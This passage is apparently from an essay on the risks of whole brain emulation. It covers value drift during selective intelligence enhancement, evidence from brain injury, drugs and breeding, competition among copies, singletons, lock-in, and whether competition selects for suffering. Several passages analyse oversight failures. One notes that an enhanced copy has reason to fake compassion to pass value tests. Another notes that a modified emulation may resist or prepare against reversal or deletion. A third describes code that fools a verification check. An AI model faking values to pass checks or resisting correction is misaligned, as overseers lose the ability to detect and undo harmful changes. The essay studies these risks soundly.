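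The procedure can still work if the average change does harm. Suppose alterations lower ability by 0.1 human units on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05. About 98% of copies come out worse, so "nearly all changes do harm" is true, but the best of 1,000 is about 0.06 units better than the original (3.24 × 0.05 − 0.1). If the gains kept adding up, a hundred rounds would add about 6 units, which would put the emulation beyond any human who has ever lived. If the average loss is 0.2 instead, the best of 1,000 will usually be worse than the original, and the procedure stalls. With a million copies per round, it would gain about 0.04 units a round.

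A brain that is harder to improve also loses more of its values for each gain in ability. In the first case, the emulation loses about 0.26 units of compassion per unit of ability gained. In the million-copy case it loses about 0.57, because the experimenter has to select more strongly for a smaller improvement. So if Hanson and Yudkowsky are nearly, but not entirely, right about fragility, an enhanced emulation is more likely to have lost its values by the time it is brilliant.

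### Evidence from patients and hens

The injuries that the optimist cites as evidence that brains are robust also show that a person can stay intelligent while his moral feelings change. *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs, Young and colleagues, 2007) studied six people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex on both sides of the brain. This region behind the forehead helps bring emotion into decisions. People with this damage typically keep normal intelligence and can state social rules correctly, but feel less compassion, shame and guilt. The study compared the six patients' answers to fifty scenarios with those of twelve people who had other brain injuries and twelve who had none.

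The groups gave similar answers to most of the scenarios, and all the groups rejected obviously selfish harms. But the six patients were considerably more willing to say yes in hard cases, such as smothering a crying baby so that soldiers won't find and kill everyone in hiding.

These patients could have passed an intelligence test, so an experimenter who selected emulations only for ability would have no reason to reject a copy with the same change. But the study is small and measures what people say about imaginary cases. It also doesn't show a shift towards cruelty, since some moral philosophers would endorse the patients' answers. And a large injury to one region is different from a thousand tiny changes spread over the whole brain.

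Age at injury seems to matter too. *Impairment of social and moral behavior related to early damage in human prefrontal cortex* (Anderson, Bechara and colleagues, 1999) describes two adults whose prefrontal cortex was damaged before they were sixteen months old. Their basic cognitive abilities were normal, but they lied, stole and showed little remorse. Unlike people injured as adults, they also reasoned poorly about moral questions. Two cases can't establish much, but they suggest that changing how a mind learns could do more harm over decades than it does in a month of testing, because an adult may still be relying on moral habits that she could no longer acquire.

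Frontotemporal dementia, in which parts of the frontal and temporal lobes waste away, changes people more gradually. *Criminal behavior in frontotemporal dementia and Alzheimer disease* (Liljegren et al., 2015) covered the records of 2,397 patients at a memory clinic. It found criminal behaviour that began during the illness in 64 of 171 patients with the behavioural form of frontotemporal dementia (37%), against 42 of 545 with Alzheimer's disease (8%). *Acquired sociopathy and frontotemporal dementia* (Mendez et al., 2005) reports interviews with patients who had committed such acts. They knew that what they had done was wrong and said they were sorry, but showed little concern about the consequences.

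That is a warning to anyone planning to check an emulation's values by asking it moral questions. The dementia comparison is imperfect in another way, since these patients also lose abilities as the disease spreads. Selection would eliminate an emulation with the same overall decline, but not one that had lost only its concern for others.

Deep brain stimulation, most often used to treat Parkinson's disease, is closer to editing because doctors can adjust the current from the implanted electrodes and usually turn it off. In *Subjectively perceived personality and mood changes associated with subthalamic stimulation in patients with Parkinson's disease* (Lewis, Maier and colleagues, 2015), caregivers reported personality changes in patients more often than the patients themselves did (ten of 23 caregivers, compared with six of 27 patients).

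*A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation of the nucleus accumbens* (Mantione et al., 2014) describes a 59-year-old man who had never cared much about music. His doctors were using the stimulation to treat severe obsessive-compulsive disorder, but while the stimulator was on, he wanted to hear only Johnny Cash. When the battery ran down, he went back to his old favourites.

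*Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens et al., 2004) describes a more troubling choice, made by a man with advanced Parkinson's disease. Brain stimulation let him move about but made him manic, and he ran up serious debts. Without it he was clear-headed but bedridden. His doctors turned the stimulation down and asked him, while he was competent, which he preferred. He chose stimulation, even though it meant living in a psychiatric hospital. An unmodified mind can knowingly approve a change in its own character to gain an ability it badly wants.

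The stimulation cases are limited evidence. Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen (2018), in *Deflating the "DBS causes personality changes" bubble*, argued that many published claims about personality rest on a small number of first-hand reports. Parkinson's disease and its drugs also affect personality, so it's often unclear which changes the electrodes caused.

The best evidence about selection, which none of these patients went through, comes from chickens. Breeders had long chosen hens partly by their individual laying records, and in shared cages the hens often pecked one another to death unless someone trimmed their beaks. Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, housed each family together and kept or rejected the whole family according to how the cage performed. Deaths reduced a cage's egg production, so families whose hens killed one another did badly. Between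 the second and third generations, annual mortality in the selected line fell from 68% to 8.8%. Over the experiment, yearly output per hen housed rose from 91 eggs to 237.

Such a steep fall in one generation may be partly due to differences between years, not just genes. But Muir still changed how hens treated one another within a few generations, without scoring them on it. The change was for the better because he scored each cage as a group. An experimenter who tests each emulation alone is using the older method, which gives a bully and a good neighbour the same score if they do equal work. She could test copies in teams instead, but that would reward loyalty to the team and would not measure how its members treat outsiders.

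Muir was selecting from existing genetic variation, most of it already compatible with being a functioning hen. Random edits to an emulated brain could be much more destructive. The experiment supports the idea that r needn't be zero, but it doesn't help us estimate r for a human mind.

### When a mind edits itself

An emulation that understood its own controls could skip the random search. Suppose an emulated woman can turn her emotions up and down. She feels guilty about missing her sister's wedding and can't concentrate, so she lowers her guilt by a tenth to finish her work. Guilt is also part of what would make her hesitate to do that, so next time she hesitates a little less.

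As an invented example, suppose that at full strength her guilt makes her refuse nine out of ten tempting opportunities to reduce it, and that her refusals fall in proportion to her guilt. On average, she makes the first cut at the tenth opportunity. Once her guilt has halved, she refuses only 45% of the time, so each further cut takes fewer than two opportunities on average. No single decision looks reckless to her when she makes it, but together they might turn her into someone who would have horrified her when she missed the wedding.

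Yudkowsky (2009), in *Changing Emotions*, says emotions are among the most dangerous things to meddle with: "Make the wrong shift, and you won't want to change back." His main example is a man who wants to spend a week as a woman, with a female brain as well as a female body. Even if the man intends to return, the woman he becomes has no obvious reason to feel bound by his plan. She may not be able to make sense of his memories, because the circuits that recorded them have changed. Yudkowsky thinks keeping the two connected would require a more complicated brain that could run both ways at once, which would be outside the range of human designs.

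People already adjust their emotions. They suppress fear at the dentist, and millions take antidepressants without becoming cruel. But these methods are weak, so perhaps people never needed an instinct for when to stop.

Feedback can also strengthen a motive. Someone who cares about strangers might increase that concern, then want to increase it further, and a zealot might strengthen his conviction until he has no doubts left. Self-editing therefore tends to exaggerate whichever motives were strongest when it began, and doesn't always lead to selfishness. A thoughtful person could also foresee that a first cut to a motive would lead to more, and make further cuts difficult in advance, but this only helps if she does it while she still cares about preventing them.

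### Safeguards and how they fail

The 2016 essay suggests that no careful person would run a hundred rounds without checking the results, and proposes long gaps between rounds. During each gap, the improved emulation would study its own brain and work out how to make the next round do less damage to its values. Eventually it might be able to improve itself with almost no further drift, and the essay suggests it could reach that point before much had gone wrong.

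Gaps between rounds also help because some kinds of madness may take years to appear. An emulation running a thousand times faster than life can live through ten years in under four days, so the delay is fairly short. But the emulation has to use the gap to protect its values, and those values may already have changed. If it has become slightly less interested in compassion, it will also be slightly less interested in research on preserving it. And if it learns nothing useful during the gaps, it will lose as much compassion over a hundred slow rounds as over a hundred fast ones.

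His other proposal was to stop early, with minds only moderately smarter than any human, and have them work on building a safe AI instead. In the invented example, with a small average loss of ability from each alteration, the trade looks like this:

| Rounds | Ability gained | Average fall in compassion | Typical wander from luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
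| 100 | 6.2 | 1.6 | 0.5 |

Thirty rounds would turn an excellent scientist into a once-in-a-generation one, and would make her less compassionate, though her friends might attribute the change to overwork. It's harder to say whether she would be intelligent enough. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* sets its target at seven standard deviations above average, roughly one person in a trillion, on the view that the philosophical problems of AI are beyond anyone alive, and recommends genetic methods for reaching it. Reaching that target by our experimenter's method would take about 113 rounds starting from an average person and about 48 starting from someone already four standard deviations above average, so the choice of person matters nearly as much as the method.

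Stopping also has to last, and Salamon says that emulation is "not a stable resting point" in *Whole Brain Emulation as a platform for creating safe Artificial General Intelligence*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman. Each additional round would give whoever ran it an advantage, so a project that stopped at thirty rounds would have to trust every other owner of the technology to stop too. The 2016 author saw this problem and concluded that strict regulation or a monopoly would be safer than wide access, at least for people who fear accidents more than they fear the monopolist.

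In a footnote, Bostrom suggests "safety pacts" as a safeguard, in which you give people you trust the power to undo your self-modifications if they think you've changed in a way you wouldn't have approved of beforehand. An upload could appoint a copy of itself as overseer, with authority to reverse the changes within a set period, because the copy would be best placed to know what the original would have approved of.

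The overseer's first difficulty is detecting the change. Suppose long interviews can measure compassion to within about 0.3 units. A fall of 0.016 in one round is then too small to detect, and an overseer who compares each version only with the previous one may approve all hundred rounds. She has to compare each version with the original. Even then, the average total fall won't reach twice her margin of error until about round 37.

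By that point she's also dealing with someone much cleverer than she is. The modified emulation remembers being her, knows which arguments move her, and may sincerely believe that it has outgrown a few prejudices. Sometimes it will be right, since people do change their minds about morality for good reasons. If she reversed every change she disliked, she would stop the emulation from learning anything important, but if she reversed too few, her oversight would be pointless. Like the Parkinson's patient, she may also decide to accept a worse character in exchange for what the new mind can do.

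The overseer also needs real control of the hardware and the saved files, and enough time before the deadline for slow problems to appear. Reversal probably means ending or suspending someone who doesn't want it and might have prepared for it. The scheme seems most useful early on, while the modified emulation is still close to human and the overseer can follow its reasoning.

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* discusses adjusting emulations' motives directly, which it calls "emulation modulation". Technicians would give emulations the digital equivalent of psychoactive drugs, test the effects on copies, and keep the treatments that made them more cooperative or better disposed. In our example, a treatment that added 0.016 units of compassion each round would cancel the average drift.

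Existing drugs suggest that changing one trait in an emulation would change others too. *Serotonin selectively influences moral judgment and behavior through effects on harm aversion* (Crockett, Clark and colleagues, 2010) reported that a dose of citalopram, an antidepressant, made healthy volunteers less willing to approve of harming one person to save several. It also made them less likely to reject unfair offers in a bargaining game where rejection leaves both players with nothing. Using the drug to make an emulation gentler would therefore also make it easier for others to cheat. A notes page for a reading group on Bostrom's book suggested that if we knew enough to design a drug that set a mind's values precisely right, we'd probably know enough to give an AI good values from the start.

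The experimenter might do better to include values in the test. If she rejects every copy whose compassion has fallen, she discards about half of them, and the best of the remaining 500 is still about 3.04 standard deviations above average in ability, so protecting one trait sacrifices very little ability. But each additional independent trait halves the number of copies that pass. With ten traits, only about one copy in a thousand passes, so she can no longer choose among copies for ability. She would also be selecting copies that *appear* compassionate, and a clever copy that wants to survive has every reason to appear that way.

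### Who goes first

All of this assumes that the original person was decent. The first scans will probably destroy the brain, and the first emulations may not work properly, so the 2016 author expected volunteers to be unusually tolerant of risk. Anyone willing to run the selection procedure on herself must also accept that most of the altered copies will be psychologically broken and that she'll delete them, so people who are horrified by this won't apply. He worried that both filters would exclude the people who'd be most careful about preserving their values.

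How volunteers are selected can affect an emulation's values as much as many rounds of editing. The most risk-tolerant 1% of people average about 2.67 standard deviations above the mean in risk tolerance. If risk tolerance correlated at −0.2 with compassion (another invented figure), volunteers from this group would start, on average, about half a standard deviation below the mean in compassion, which is as much as the emulation in our example loses in 33 rounds.

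The correlation might easily go the other way for some volunteers. People who give a kidney to a stranger also accept surgery that has no medical benefit for them. Someone might agree to a destructive scan because she thinks the world needs a trustworthy emulation before it gets an untrustworthy AI. The 2016 author noted that people who want to upload themselves often worry about AI safety too, though he thought this would have a weaker influence on who volunteers. Hanson expects the first scans to be of people at the peak of their careers, which selects for ability and ambition but is little evidence of kindness.

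One commenter proposed scanning the frozen brains of people who had arranged to be preserved after death, instead of using living volunteers. These people have less to lose, so the project could select for good judgement rather than willingness to take the risk. But they consented to being revived, and few would have agreed to wake up as the starting point for a thousand damaged copies. A government with sole control of the technology could instead ask a cautious, compassionate living person, but she might refuse after reading what the procedure involves.

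## How competition among emulations could select their values

The values of a population of emulations can change even if nobody edits their minds. Suppose technicians scan a thousand people and never alter the files. One is an accountant who likes her job and doesn't mind how many copies of her are made. Another is equally good at accounting but insists on free weekends and doesn't want to be copied. Ten years later, copies of her might make up half the accountants on Earth, while there would still be only one of him. The average emulation's values would then be closer to hers, even though neither of them had changed. Nobody would have chosen this result, whereas the experimenter who bred emulations for intelligence at least chose which ones to copy.

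### Wages at the cost of hardware

Suppose a skilled emulation can earn $50 an hour and the computer that runs her rents for $1. Anyone who makes another copy of her gains $49 an hour, so people keep making copies. The copies compete for work and computers, which lowers wages and raises rents until an hour's pay barely covers an hour's hardware. A passage from *The Age of Em* reproduced at Econlib compares this to the world of Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output.

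The passage assumes that enough emulations are willing to copy themselves to fill new jobs, and that they have not organized to avoid competing with one another. The first assumption is easy to satisfy, since copies of one willing accountant could fill every accounting job in the world. For the same reason, an agreement to limit copying would have to cover practically everyone.

Humans have mostly escaped this trap for two centuries, and Bostrom thinks that's because we reproduce slowly and don't especially want to maximize our offspring. A man who did want that would donate sperm as often as he could. Uploads have no pregnancy or childhood, so their numbers could double in days or less. A government that guaranteed every upload an income and let them copy freely would soon go bankrupt, however fast the economy grew. Moving into space would help only for a while. As Bostrom points out, even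 if we expanded in all directions at the speed of light, the volume within our reach would grow only with the cube of time, while unrestricted copying would increase the population exponentially.

Once wages only just cover living costs, an emulation can't afford even small indulgences. If it spends a twentieth of its income on singing, it can't pay its rent. Shulman points out that even a modest advantage in productivity would let a new lineage, meaning an emulation and all the copies descended from it, outbid the others for hardware.

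The economist Bryan Caplan, reviewing Hanson's book at Econlib (2016), asked why emulations wouldn't mostly be copies of the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. This was a criticism of the book, which describes emulations' social lives in detail. If Caplan is right, selection among existing people could change values a great deal before anyone learns how to edit a brain.

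### Bostrom's two scenarios

Bostrom's 2004 paper argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, that evolution will probably keep producing richer and more valuable forms of life because it has done so in the past. He notes that our own past is poor evidence for this, because even if life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it began, everyone able to think about the question would live on one of the other 0.1%. He also describes two ways the trend could stop while minds and economies keep getting more complex.

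In the first scenario, called "mindless outsourcers," engineers learn to isolate parts of an uploaded mind and connect them to parts of other minds. Modules that follow a common standard work together better, so they spread. An upload stops doing its own arithmetic because it can rent a better arithmetic module. Then it hires a module to put its thoughts into words, and eventually an executive module that reads its goals and manages its affairs. Uploads that still do these things for themselves gradually lose out. The result might be an empty future, in which the economy is full of structures far more intricate than a brain but nobody is conscious.

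Outsourcing mental functions may not go far enough to eliminate human-like minds. Bostrom allows that bundles of abilities about the size of a human mind could be the most efficient, if a mathematical module has to be fitted to a particular language module and both to a particular executive module. But he sees no good reason to be confident of this. If Hanson is right that brains resemble old software nobody can read, the first emulations would be very hard to take apart, which would partly protect human-like minds for a while.

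The other scenario, all work and no fun, needs much less technology. The workers stay conscious, but joking, dancing, friendship and philosophy no longer help anyone to survive, while repetitive labour "aimed at improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure" does. Caplan's workaholics could come close to this scenario without any modules.

Seemingly useless human activities such as wit and music may have evolved to display fitness, as a peacock's tail shows that its owner is healthy enough to grow one. Competition might preserve such activities if emulations still needed to show off, but Bostrom doubts that they would. Much display in nature serves to attract mates, whereas emulations reproduce by copying. They could also prove their quality with fewer resources by letting an auditor inspect them. And some kinds of display may not be worth preserving, such as the potlatch ceremonies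 of the Kwakiutl people, in which rival chiefs publicly destroyed great quantities of their own wealth.

Bostrom says we have no strong reason to think that either scenario is the default, and no strong reason to think otherwise. That seems about right for the outsourcing scenario. I think "all work and no fun" is somewhat more likely if copying is cheap and there is no regulation, because the people it requires already exist.

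### Nine per cent against ten

Selection can be quick even when the advantage is slight. Suppose people who value leisure start with 99% of all resources and pure reproducers have the other 1%. The leisured group spends a little on enjoying itself, so its resources grow 9% a period while the reproducers' grow 10%. They draw level after *n* periods, where

99 × (1.09 / 1.10)ⁿ = 1, so n = ln 99 / ln(1.10 / 1.09) ≈ 503.

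The reproducers double about every 7.3 periods, so this takes about 69 doublings, or under six years if they double once a month. If the leisured group grows at 5%, the two groups reach equal size in about 14 months.

Bostrom calls agents eudaemonic if they have kept consciousness and an interest in things beyond survival. Fitness-maximizers might outcompete these agents by taking over their resources until no eudaemonic agents are left. Or the eudaemonic agents might survive indefinitely, in undiminished numbers, but own a smaller and smaller share of all resources. Bostrom calls the second outcome a disaster too, because the maximizers use up resources that could have supported better lives.

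This would be a much milder disaster, though. By the time the groups in the example are equally wealthy, the leisured group is about seven billion billion times richer than when it started, so its members might not notice the loss of half the universe. If they keep their property, the value of the future is well above zero unless the reproducers' lives are bad.

The example also assumes that growth can continue for 69 doublings, which is doubtful. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts and the Sun emits about 4 × 10²⁶, so after about 44 doublings we would be using the Sun's entire output. If energy use grows in proportion to resources and growth stops at that point, the leisured group still holds about 80% of all resources. After that, how fast people can expand their holdings matters less than whether they can keep them.

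Christiano (2013) gives a different reply in *Why might the future be good?*, arguing that people who care about good outcomes don't have to grow more slowly. If I want to fill the universe with happy people and you want to fill it with copies of yourself, I should first gather resources as hard as you do, and spend them on happiness later. In the example, my resources would then grow at 10% as well. On this view, selection favours patient people, whether they are selfish or kind. Investors who can wait end up with most of the money, and people who care only about their own near future end up with very little influence over the distant future.

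Christiano gives two reasons why evolution hasn't already worked like this. Animals don't plan centuries ahead, so they had to evolve direct urges to eat and breed. Parents also can't pass on their values reliably, because a child is a very imperfect copy of a parent. Emulations would almost completely remove the second obstacle. He expects a future shaped by people's long-term preferences to be modestly worse than one shaped by his own, perhaps by a factor of 10 but probably not 1,000.

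A commenter objected that minds able to hold their values steady and plan over such distances might be too inefficient to survive competition with other designs. Christiano agreed that values could change in important ways during the transition to machine intelligence and that his argument hadn't addressed this. He put the chance that we'd handle it at between 50% and 90%.

I think the argument answers the claim that kind emulations must lose, but until the competition ends, a patient altruist has to live exactly like a pure reproducer, with no leisure and as many copies as she can support. If that takes a million years, everyone will work without any fun for all that time, even though half the workers are saving for something better. She also has to remain an altruist throughout, and she never gets to use her savings if the competition never ends.

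### The case for a singleton

One precaution is to prevent pure reproducers from appearing. Verifying copies catches random errors, but enhancement and ordinary growth can still change people unpredictably. Bostrom adds that sharing modules or hearing a persuasive new idea can do the same. To rule out all these changes, a society might have to ban personal experimentation and stop changing altogether.

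Preventing emulations' values from mutating would not be enough, because some people alive now would upload, copy themselves as often as possible and happily give up leisure to do it. These people would also have to disappear somehow, and Bostrom can't see any practical and ethical way for that to happen.

He therefore wants to change which traits give a competitive advantage. A government could tax outsourcing and use the money to subsidize eudaemonic minds. It wouldn't need to eliminate other agents, since a robot that owns property and feels nothing might make everyone else richer. Private funding from people who value eudaemonic minds might not be enough, because more efficient agents might steal other agents' property or bribe governments to favour them, and nobody yet owns the resources of space. Some eudaemonic agents would also have descendants who don't share their tastes. And a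 million people who all want humour to exist in the distant future could each leave the others to pay for it.

But a country with such a tax would grow more slowly than a country without one, so selection would start again among countries. Leaders who foresaw this might drop the tax before any other country had outgrown theirs. Bostrom concludes that only a *singleton*, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, could keep evolution under control. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance, or even a moral code that everybody enforces, and it could leave most people alone most of the time. He also warns that creating one might make an oppressive regime global and permanent.

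Bostrom considers whether a general war might lead to the same outcome. Advanced minds might be able to commit permanently to an alliance and prove that they had done so. Rival coalitions would then compete for the support of anyone still uncommitted, including eudaemonic agents, and those who had joined the winning side would be permanently safe. But this would still end in something like a singleton, after a very destructive war.

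Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, is less sure that a single power is necessary, and thinks that strong agreements among several powers or a large advantage of defence over attack could also stop competition from deciding the future. For example, hunter-gatherers on remote islands kept their way of life for thousands of years after farmers had taken most good land elsewhere, until ships could reach them. If competition wins unless one of these three conditions holds, we can estimate the risk by multiplying the chances that each fails, given that the previous ones have failed. Someone who puts all three at 50% gets at least a one in eight chance that competition decides the future, provided that humanity doesn't first die out or lose control to AI. To dismiss the danger, you'd have to be very confident that at least one of the three will hold.

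### Superorganisms

Shulman's 2010 paper suggests that emulations might build a singleton more easily than humans would, because competition would favour superorganisms, which are groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

Most of their advantage comes from being able to delete copies without anyone objecting. Suppose an emulated programmer is at her best one morning, when she is rested and interested in the problem. Her owner saves that state. Whenever a short job comes in, he starts a copy from the saved state, lets it finish and deletes it, so no copy ever gets tired or bored. Shulman thinks this could multiply output severalfold for any task that takes less than about an hour. An emulation who cared mainly about her own survival would try to escape, but one who thought of deletion as forgetting a morning's work would agree to it. Some people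 already think roughly like this. In a survey that Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned toward the view that you'd survive if a machine destroyed your body and built an identical one elsewhere.

Resets also prevent values from drifting. If every copy works for an hour and is then replaced, a billion copies can run a ministry for a century without any of them having more than an hour of experience beyond the original's. Their owner can test the original as thoroughly as he likes before he trusts it. Shulman imagines an army, a civil service and a police force staffed by such copies, perhaps with one assigned to watch each of the other residents. They could enforce a liberal constitution, a ban on dangerous experiments, or an appalling and permanent totalitarianism.

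War would also favour superorganisms. In one of Shulman's examples, a country can destroy its rival completely, but retaliation will kill 90% of its own inhabitants. That would be a catastrophe for ordinary people, but a superorganism could replace its dead as soon as it had built new computers with the spoils, so it might well attack.

Hanson disagreed in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He said shared values help people coordinate, but contracts, property and trade achieve most of the same gains much more easily. An emulation could agree before its creation to start with certain resources and to have its life end when it can't pay for itself. This would select for people who accept such terms peacefully, but they are much easier to find than people who are totally devoted to a group. Emulations would need property rights in any case to protect themselves from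 other people's copies, and extending those rights to their own copies would take little extra effort.

Hanson also thinks shared values are hard to maintain. Loyalty is fairly strong within one brain or a small team, but much weaker across a nation, despite the efforts of evolution and businesses. If one copy learns plumbing and another learns surgery, there may be no way to merge them into a single mind that knows both. The owner can reset the surgeon every evening and lose what she learned, or let her keep learning and accept that she will gradually become a different person. Hanson later added that workers copied from one intensively trained emulation would naturally coordinate a bit better, but he saw no reason for this to extend to a whole civilization.

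I think Hanson is right about most commerce. He is less convincing about war and policing, because contracts need someone to enforce them, and Shulman's method provides a loyal police force. The disagreement matters for values because many lineages go on competing in Hanson's world, which is the situation Bostrom fears, whereas a few early emulations may decide the outcome in Shulman's. Shulman therefore recommends choosing and testing those emulations very carefully.

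His proposal for treaties seems shakier. He suggests that rival superorganisms could police each other with joint teams, protected by published software that both sides have inspected. Assadi describes a 2015 programming contest that asked entrants to write innocent-looking code for checking nuclear warheads under a disarmament treaty. The winner changed how many bytes the program compared, so that an object with very little fissile material would pass as a real warhead. Superorganisms would have more people than we do to inspect the code, but also more to write it.

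### Exact copying and lock-in

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) discusses in much more detail how an institution could keep its values for millions of years. Most of its argument is about newly designed AI, but some of it applies directly to emulations.

Preserving the file is the easy part. If each stored copy of a given bit has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, and errors in different copies are independent, a majority vote among three copies is wrong about three times in a trillion. With five copies, it's wrong about once in a hundred thousand trillion. Keeping copies on different continents prevents one earthquake from destroying them all. So people could wake a mind stored long ago and ask what it thought about a dilemma that didn't exist in its own time, which they can't do with the Bible's authors.

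Error correction only guarantees that the computer runs the program properly. It can't stop a mind's values from changing as it learns, and a mind that never learns is useless for most jobs. Finnveden and colleagues suggest waking a fresh copy of the original for important decisions, telling it only what it needs to know, and giving several copies the facts in different orders to see whether they agree. Workers who need long experience would be supervised by others with less experience. An institution that was very worried about drift could ban philosophy. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal source of drift it wanted to. They also say that treating human minds in some of these ways would raise severe ethical problems.

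Emulations are particularly prone to conflict because people want things for themselves. Two identical copies of a selfish man have different goals, since each wants his own happiness, so perfect copying could preserve their conflict for a billion years.

More importantly, exact copying doesn't stop selection. Neither the accountant at the start of this section nor the man who likes his weekends ever drifts, but she takes over because there are more copies of her every year. In the growth example, both groups could have stable values and the reproducers would still catch up after 503 periods. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming an institution that already dominates the world and can stop others from building rivals. Error correction therefore works well against drift within a lineage, but preventing selection between lineages also requires such an institution.

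It isn't clear how far to trust these claims over such long periods. In the Cold Takes post *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky listed lock-in among the weakest parts of his case that this century could be decisive, and called his main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* argues far more carefully that stability is feasible, but hardly discusses whether anyone would choose it.Kind values are also not the only ones that could be locked in, since a technique that can preserve them for a billion years would work equally well for cruel ones.

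### Would competition select for suffering?

The scenarios so far lead to an empty or impoverished future. A future of mindless outsourcers is worth about zero, and a future of drudges is worth a little more or less than that, so neither is much worse than extinction. Competition alone would produce a seriously negative future only if suffering made workers more productive, or at least reduced their output too little for anyone to bother removing it.

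Hanson expects emulations to work most of the time for near-subsistence wages, and most of them to be temporary copies that end after a short task. He still thinks most of their lives would be worth living. In *Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group thread on Bostrom's book, a commenter others call Robin, evidently Hanson, says that a low wage is nothing like slavery. Poor emulations would work long hours, but they'd have no hunger, cold, sickness or pain unless they wanted them, and their virtual surroundings could look luxurious to us. Another commenter replied that emulations who care about luxury would lose out to those who don't. That may well be true, but being indifferent to luxury wouldn't make an emulation suffer.

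Hanson also points out that almost every human lived near subsistence until a few hundred years ago. Caplan, in another post at Econlib (2016), thinks the scenario is "very bright" when described in plain English and that Hanson's lurid wording frightens people unnecessarily. I find this somewhat reassuring about poverty. It's weaker evidence about selection, because no one made a billion copies of our most compliant ancestors.

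In a 2016 Econlib post, Caplan says that docile slaves are more profitable than defiant ones because their owners don't have to spend resources on torturing and scaring them. Owners sent rebellious slaves to "breakers" for this reason. With emulations, an owner could skip the breaking and copy someone who was already willing. This would be appalling, but the argument suggests that competition would tend to reduce the use of terror.

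Some experiments have tested whether unpleasantness makes people more productive, though none comes close to the case of competing emulations. In *Happiness and Productivity* (2015), Oswald, Proto and Sgroi made randomly chosen volunteers happier, for instance by showing them a comedy clip, and paid them for adding up numbers correctly. The happier volunteers were about 12% more productive. In *The Behavioralist Visits the Factory* (2012), Hossain and List told some teams in a Chinese factory that they had provisionally earned a bonus and would lose it if they missed a target. Other teams were offered the same bonus for reaching the target. The threat of loss raised team productivity by about 1% more than the ordinary offer did. Where emulations' wages only just cover their hardware, even 1% could decide which lineage survives.

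In the classic experiment on pain, published in 1908, Yerkes and Dodson gave mice electric shocks for entering the wrong one of two boxes. When the boxes were easy to tell apart, stronger shocks made the mice learn faster. When the difference was hard to see, moderate shocks worked best and the strongest ones slowed learning. If emulations respond similarly, severe pain would be a poor way to motivate researchers but might be a fairly good way to motivate workers in simple, boring jobs, though ordinary software is likely to take over those jobs.

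All of these compare one reward or punishment with another in minds that evolution had already built. People who can edit emulations may have other options, because motivation seems to depend largely on the difference between how good and bad outcomes feel. One worker might feel +1 during an hour of good work and −9 during an hour of bad work, while another feels +9 and −1. Each gains 10 by working well, so in a simple model they make the same decisions. Over ten hours, two of which go badly, the first worker's total is −10 and the second's is +70. If their output is the same, competition won't favour either of them, and which one becomes widespread will depend on which design the designers start with and whether they care how the workers feel.

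Real brains are probably more complicated. Pain grabs attention in a way that a slightly smaller pleasure doesn't, and people born unable to feel pain often injure themselves badly, even when they know the dangers. Assadi says that digital workers might evolve "more joy in their work, or more fear of underperforming", but he doesn't say whether their lives would be good. Christiano doubts that any law of nature makes productive people happy, and he says that minds might crave survival but feel no joy.

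The early history of farming shows how a way of life can spread even when it leaves people worse off. Farmers could feed more people from the same land, so they gradually displaced hunter-gatherers, although, as Assadi notes, early farmers were more malnourished and diseased. Their suffering didn't have to benefit anyone to persist, because it came with a more productive way of getting food and no one could remove it. Emulations could carry suffering in the same way if, for example, the anxiety that keeps someone awake at night also makes her check her figures twice.

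Making emulations less anxious might be very cheap per copy. If a billion copies come from one file, a billion dollars of research into reducing their anxiety costs a dollar per copy. A lineage made less anxious without losing any accuracy would hardly be at a disadvantage, and it might find it easier to recruit. The low cost only helps if someone understands the brain well enough to make the change and wants to make it.

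Shulman's method of resetting workers could make employers more or less likely to use fear. Fear is a bad long-term policy with human employees because they burn out, resent their employer and leave. An emulation that will exist for forty minutes has no time to do any of these things, so an employer could frighten it into working frantically and then delete it. But the employer has already saved the state in which it works best, and for most skilled jobs that's probably a calm, interested person on a good morning. I'd guess that employers would usually use the calm state, but it wouldn't take many exceptions to matter. Suppose competition has made 90% of working hours so dull that they are worth only 0.1 each, and the other 10% are frightened hours worth −1. The average is then −0.01, slightly worse than nothing. If the dull hours had kept enough friendship and jokes to be worth 0.5, the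 same amount of fear would have left the average at +0.35. Making work duller therefore reduces the amount of suffering needed to make the future negative, even though it adds no suffering itself.

Competition among emulations could produce an outcome worse than extinction, but the evidence for this is thin, and most of what we have suggests that misery is a rather inefficient way to get good work out of anybody. If competition produces a negative total, I expect it to be only slightly negative, like the −0.01, and far from a world of torture.

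Competition may even offer some protection against the worst cases, because cruelty for its own sake uses up computers that could be earning money. A sadist who spends his income on running a thousand victims would lose ground to emulations that spend theirs on copying themselves, as would someone who spends it on music. A singleton, meaning a single ruler with no competitors, would not face this pressure and could subsidize music and philosophy for everyone or run the thousand victims. In *The Future of Darwinism*, Tomasik (2013) holds Darwinian competition ultimately responsible for all the suffering in the world, but still thinks that ending it would probably not end suffering.

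## When a small change in goals makes a small difference

Enhancement and competition could both leave a powerful mind with slightly different goals from the ones it started with. According to the 2016 essay, it is safer to change how much a mind values something than to remove that value, and the difference grows as the mind becomes more powerful. The essay contains no calculation, but one is fairly easy to supply.

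We can treat a goal as a function that gives every possible outcome a score. A mind with that goal brings about the highest-scoring outcome it can reach. People are less consistent than this, and their emulations would be too, but the simplification lets us say exactly how two goals differ.

### Four kinds of change

Suppose an emulated woman called Ruth cares about her friends' welfare, play and status, each for its own sake:

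score = 0.5 × welfare + 0.3 × play + 0.2 × status

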